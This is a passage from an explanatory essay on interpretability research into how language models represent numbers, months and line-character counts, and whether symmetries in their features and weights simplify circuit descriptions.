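The evidence about the weights is weaker. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a formula with 27 adjustable numbers to each important neuron's input across all 10,000 sums. When they replaced the real inputs with the fitted values, the model kept about 75% of its performance. But there were 4,587 such neurons, so the formulas still contain about 124,000 numbers in total. The researchers also couldn't isolate how the model turns the helices for a and b into one for a + b. They suspect it uses the trigonometric identities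 behind modular addition, but they haven't shown a repeated pattern in the weights that does this.

### Adding months in base ten

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B adds months as ordinary numbers instead of rotating the month circle, even though language models have circles for both. Asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later converts 14 to February.

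The researchers showed this by moving activations between prompts. When they took the part that represents the total from "6+8=" and inserted it into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. In the other direction, activations from the question about August made the model complete an unrelated sum with 14. This worked in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were too high by exactly 100. Two questions with the totals 9 and 21 produced different numbers, although a circle with twelve positions would represent both totals identically, as September.

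This is compatible with what Engels and colleagues found. Moving the point on the circle changes which month goes into the sum, but the model can still do the sum in base ten. This also fits the model's mistakes, most of which occur when the answer passes the end of the cycle, as in two months after December. Under a cyclic symmetry, December would be no different from any other month.

Much of the addition takes place in 28 neurons of one layer, about 0.2% of the layer's neurons. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while setting all the layer's other neurons to zero reduced it only to 86%. All but one of the neurons that matter for months, weekdays and hours are among the same 28.

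The addition neurons form groups by period, but not complete families of copies. One neuron combines a signal for starting hours divisible by five with a signal for durations that are one more than a multiple of five. A complete family would include every independent shift of the hour and the duration, which gives 5 × 5 = 25 versions of this neuron, but the layer has only 28 addition neurons across all periods.

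The neurons still shorten the description a good deal, because the model reuses one addition mechanism in four tasks, so understanding it once explains a step in each. This reuse doesn't require symmetry. Feucht and colleagues haven't worked out how the model converts 14 to February, and they studied only one model.

### Counting characters in a line

The best evidence of symmetry in a language model's weights comes from the task of predicting line breaks. Many documents break their lines at a fixed width, so a model has to count the characters in the current line, compare the count with the width of earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits. Because it receives tokens rather than characters, it must also learn how long each token is.

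In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) examined how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to break a line of text. They found ten features for the number of characters since the last line break. Each responds to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55, and the ranges overlap and get wider as the count rises. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 trace a winding curve, and six directions account for 95% of their variation. Replacing the activations within those six directions with those for a different count changed whether the model broke the line.

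The paper, which Olah co-authored, compares these features to the curve detectors in vision models, since both divide a continuous quantity among overlapping detectors. The transformation here is adding characters to the line instead of rotating a curve.

#### The same rule in an attention head

To notice that a line is nearly full, certain attention heads compare the current count i with the width k of an earlier line. The width is stored at the line break that ended that line. Gurnee and colleagues multiplied the vectors for counts by the head's query matrix and those for widths by its key matrix. Each count then lined up with a slightly larger width, so the attention score is roughly a function of the difference:

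score(i, k) ≈ s(k − i)

Adding one character to both the count and the width leaves the attention score unchanged. Equivariant circuits follow the same rule, with weights in place of attention scores. The symmetry is in the weights as well as the activations, because the query and key matrices are fixed after training. With 150 counts and 150 widths there are 22,500 scores, and exact symmetry would reduce these to 299, one for each difference from −149 to 149. The difference at which the score peaks is nearly enough to describe what the head does.

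The match is approximate. The features cover wider ranges later in a line, so one extra character makes less difference there than early on. A line also has a beginning and an end, so the shifts don't form a group in the strict sense. Gurnee and colleagues show the pattern in pictures but don't report how far the scores depart from it.

The rule also depends on the shape of the curve. A single matrix can move every point to the next if the curve is made of cosine and sine waves, as in modular addition, but this is impossible for most winding curves. The counting curve is close to one made of waves. Waves explained at most 10% less of its variation than the same number of best-fitting directions.

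One head isn't precise enough, since it can give similar outputs when 5 or 17 characters remain. The model therefore combines several heads whose scores peak at different distances from the end of the line. These heads usually come in sets of about three, and the sets recur in several layers. The heads in a set are roughly shifted copies of one another, so a description can explain one head and list the offsets of the others.

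The heads that produce the count are less regular. Each one attends to the last line break for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. It roughly estimates the count as the number of tokens times four, the average token length, with a correction for unusually long or short tokens. The heads share this method but cover different parts of the line, so a description of them has to include each head's range. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93 (1 would be perfect), and eleven in the first two layers reach 0.97.

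T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* repeated parts of this study on publicly available models and also found features that respond to a limited range of positions.

### Symmetry in word statistics

Rotated curve detectors make sense because photographs contain curves at every angle. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar explanation for why language models represent the months in a circle. How often two months appear near each other in text depends mostly on how far apart they are in the year, so January and February appear together about as often as November and December.

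Their theory concerns word embeddings, simple models that assign one vector to each word. Earlier work showed that training makes the dot product of two words' vectors match a number M, roughly the logarithm of how often the words appear together compared with chance. If M depends only on the distance between two months, the dot products of the months' vectors have to form a table in which each row is the previous row shifted by one place.

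A toy year with four seasons shows why this leads to a circle. Let M be 1 for a season with itself, 0 for neighbouring seasons and −1 for opposite ones. The vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) have these dot products, and they lie a quarter turn apart. For twelve months and a more complicated M, Karkada and colleagues prove that the vectors consist of cosine and sine waves around the year. When M falls off smoothly as months get further apart, the slowest wave is the strongest and forms the circle, and the faster ones add ripples. Historical years don't repeat in a cycle, so their vectors form an open, rippled curve.

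The circle of months remained even when the researchers removed all the data on months appearing together, because many other words are seasonal too. For example, "ski" appears more often near "December", and "beach" near "August". Activations in large language models had similar shapes, but the proof covers only word embeddings.

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theory to other groups and measures how well the symmetry describes the data. Its most interesting case is the 24 major and minor chords in 371 Bach chorales. Shifting every chord by the same interval, or inverting it so that rising intervals become falling ones, should leave the statistics unchanged.

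| Assumption about the 24 chords | Free numbers | Share of the variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 100% |
| Shifts leave M unchanged | 26 | 83.0% |
| Shifts and inversions leave M unchanged | 19 | 82.2% |

Shifts account for most of the compression. Inversions remove seven more numbers with almost no added error, which is good evidence that the symmetry is real. This compression has a measured error, unlike the fiftyfold estimate for the curve circuit.

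Storan and colleagues also apply the theory to stars and other celestial objects, where the group is all rotations of a sphere. In five of the seven language models they examined, the activations for these objects followed the wave patterns the theory predicts for a sphere.

These results explain why features have certain shapes. They explain much less about circuits, since a model can learn to arrange the months in a circle from word statistics and still add them in base ten. Some symmetries also simplify little. Karkada and colleagues cite related work that derives the parallelogram of "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" from word statistics. If n such pairs all differed by the same vector, n + 1 vectors would replace 2n, a reduction of at most half, as with a mirrored pair of dog-snout detectors in a vision network.

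### Why the comparison is harder than in vision

The most basic difficulty is that researchers don't know which transformations to try. Weekdays, months, numbers, chords and stars are a small part of what people write about, and no obvious group acts on "breakfast" or "justice". Engels and colleagues found few interpretable multi-dimensional features besides the calendar circles. They don't know whether their method missed others, whether the rest have too many dimensions to recognise, or whether few exist.

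Superposition hides the families that do exist. Engels and colleagues suggest that activations are sums of many features, each of which may occupy a plane or a higher-dimensional space, and that these spaces are nearly at right angles to each other. A sparse autoencoder splits a single circle into many directions, as with InceptionV1's curves, and researchers have to regroup them.

Sorting the coordinates of the residual stream wouldn't help. In InceptionV1, the ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so individual neurons have some significance. No such function acts on the coordinates of the residual stream. Apart from complications with normalisation, one could rotate all its vectors by the same matrix, adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and get the same outputs. Researchers therefore have to find the features before they can compare weights. Gurnee and colleagues first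 tried to skip this step and made little progress, partly because they were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent separately.

Attention adds a further problem because it changes with the text. Gurnee and colleagues inserted the characters "@@" into a line without changing its length. In listings of changes to computer code, "@@" marks a place where a count might restart. Some of the counting heads attended to it as well as to the last line break. This disrupted the prediction of a line break, which had a probability of 0.79 in the original text. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect.

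The boundary heads suggest a way around this. Their attention varies with the text, but the matrices that produce it are fixed and show the symmetry when applied to the right vectors. The method works only where someone has already found such vectors. The automatic labels researchers use to sort features aren't reliable enough to find them, and T-Tech reports that these labels often fail to describe a feature's role in counting.

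### Recurring types of attention head

Structures other than symmetry may also shorten the description of a circuit. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "complexity tax" for the extra effort of understanding a computation as many separate features when it has a simpler structure. The counting curve reduced this tax in their study, but they expect other circuits to need other tools, such as hierarchies of features or large-scale patterns in the weights.

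Attention heads that do the same job are a promising candidate for repeated structure in language models. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and make the token that followed it more likely to come next. Successor heads help a model step from one item in a series to the next, such as from Monday to Tuesday. A researcher who knows these types can look for them in a new model, just as one can look for known circuit motifs in a vision network.

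Kantamneni and Tegmark tested a classification of this kind in GPT-J. They selected the 20 of its 448 heads that mattered most for addition. Eleven mainly move the helices for a and b to the end of the sum, five pass the helix for a + b to the output, and four do some of both. They then replaced the outputs of the first two types with outputs predicted from the classification and left the four mixed heads unrestricted. This preserved almost 80% of the effect of all 20 heads, so a short description covers most of what the heads contribute.

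A type is a looser description than a symmetry, though. The rule for boundary heads predicts one attention score from another, and changing the offset gives the scores of the next head in the set. If two heads are both induction heads, we can predict how they behave on repeated text, but their matrices may have little in common, and each can also have functions the label doesn't cover.
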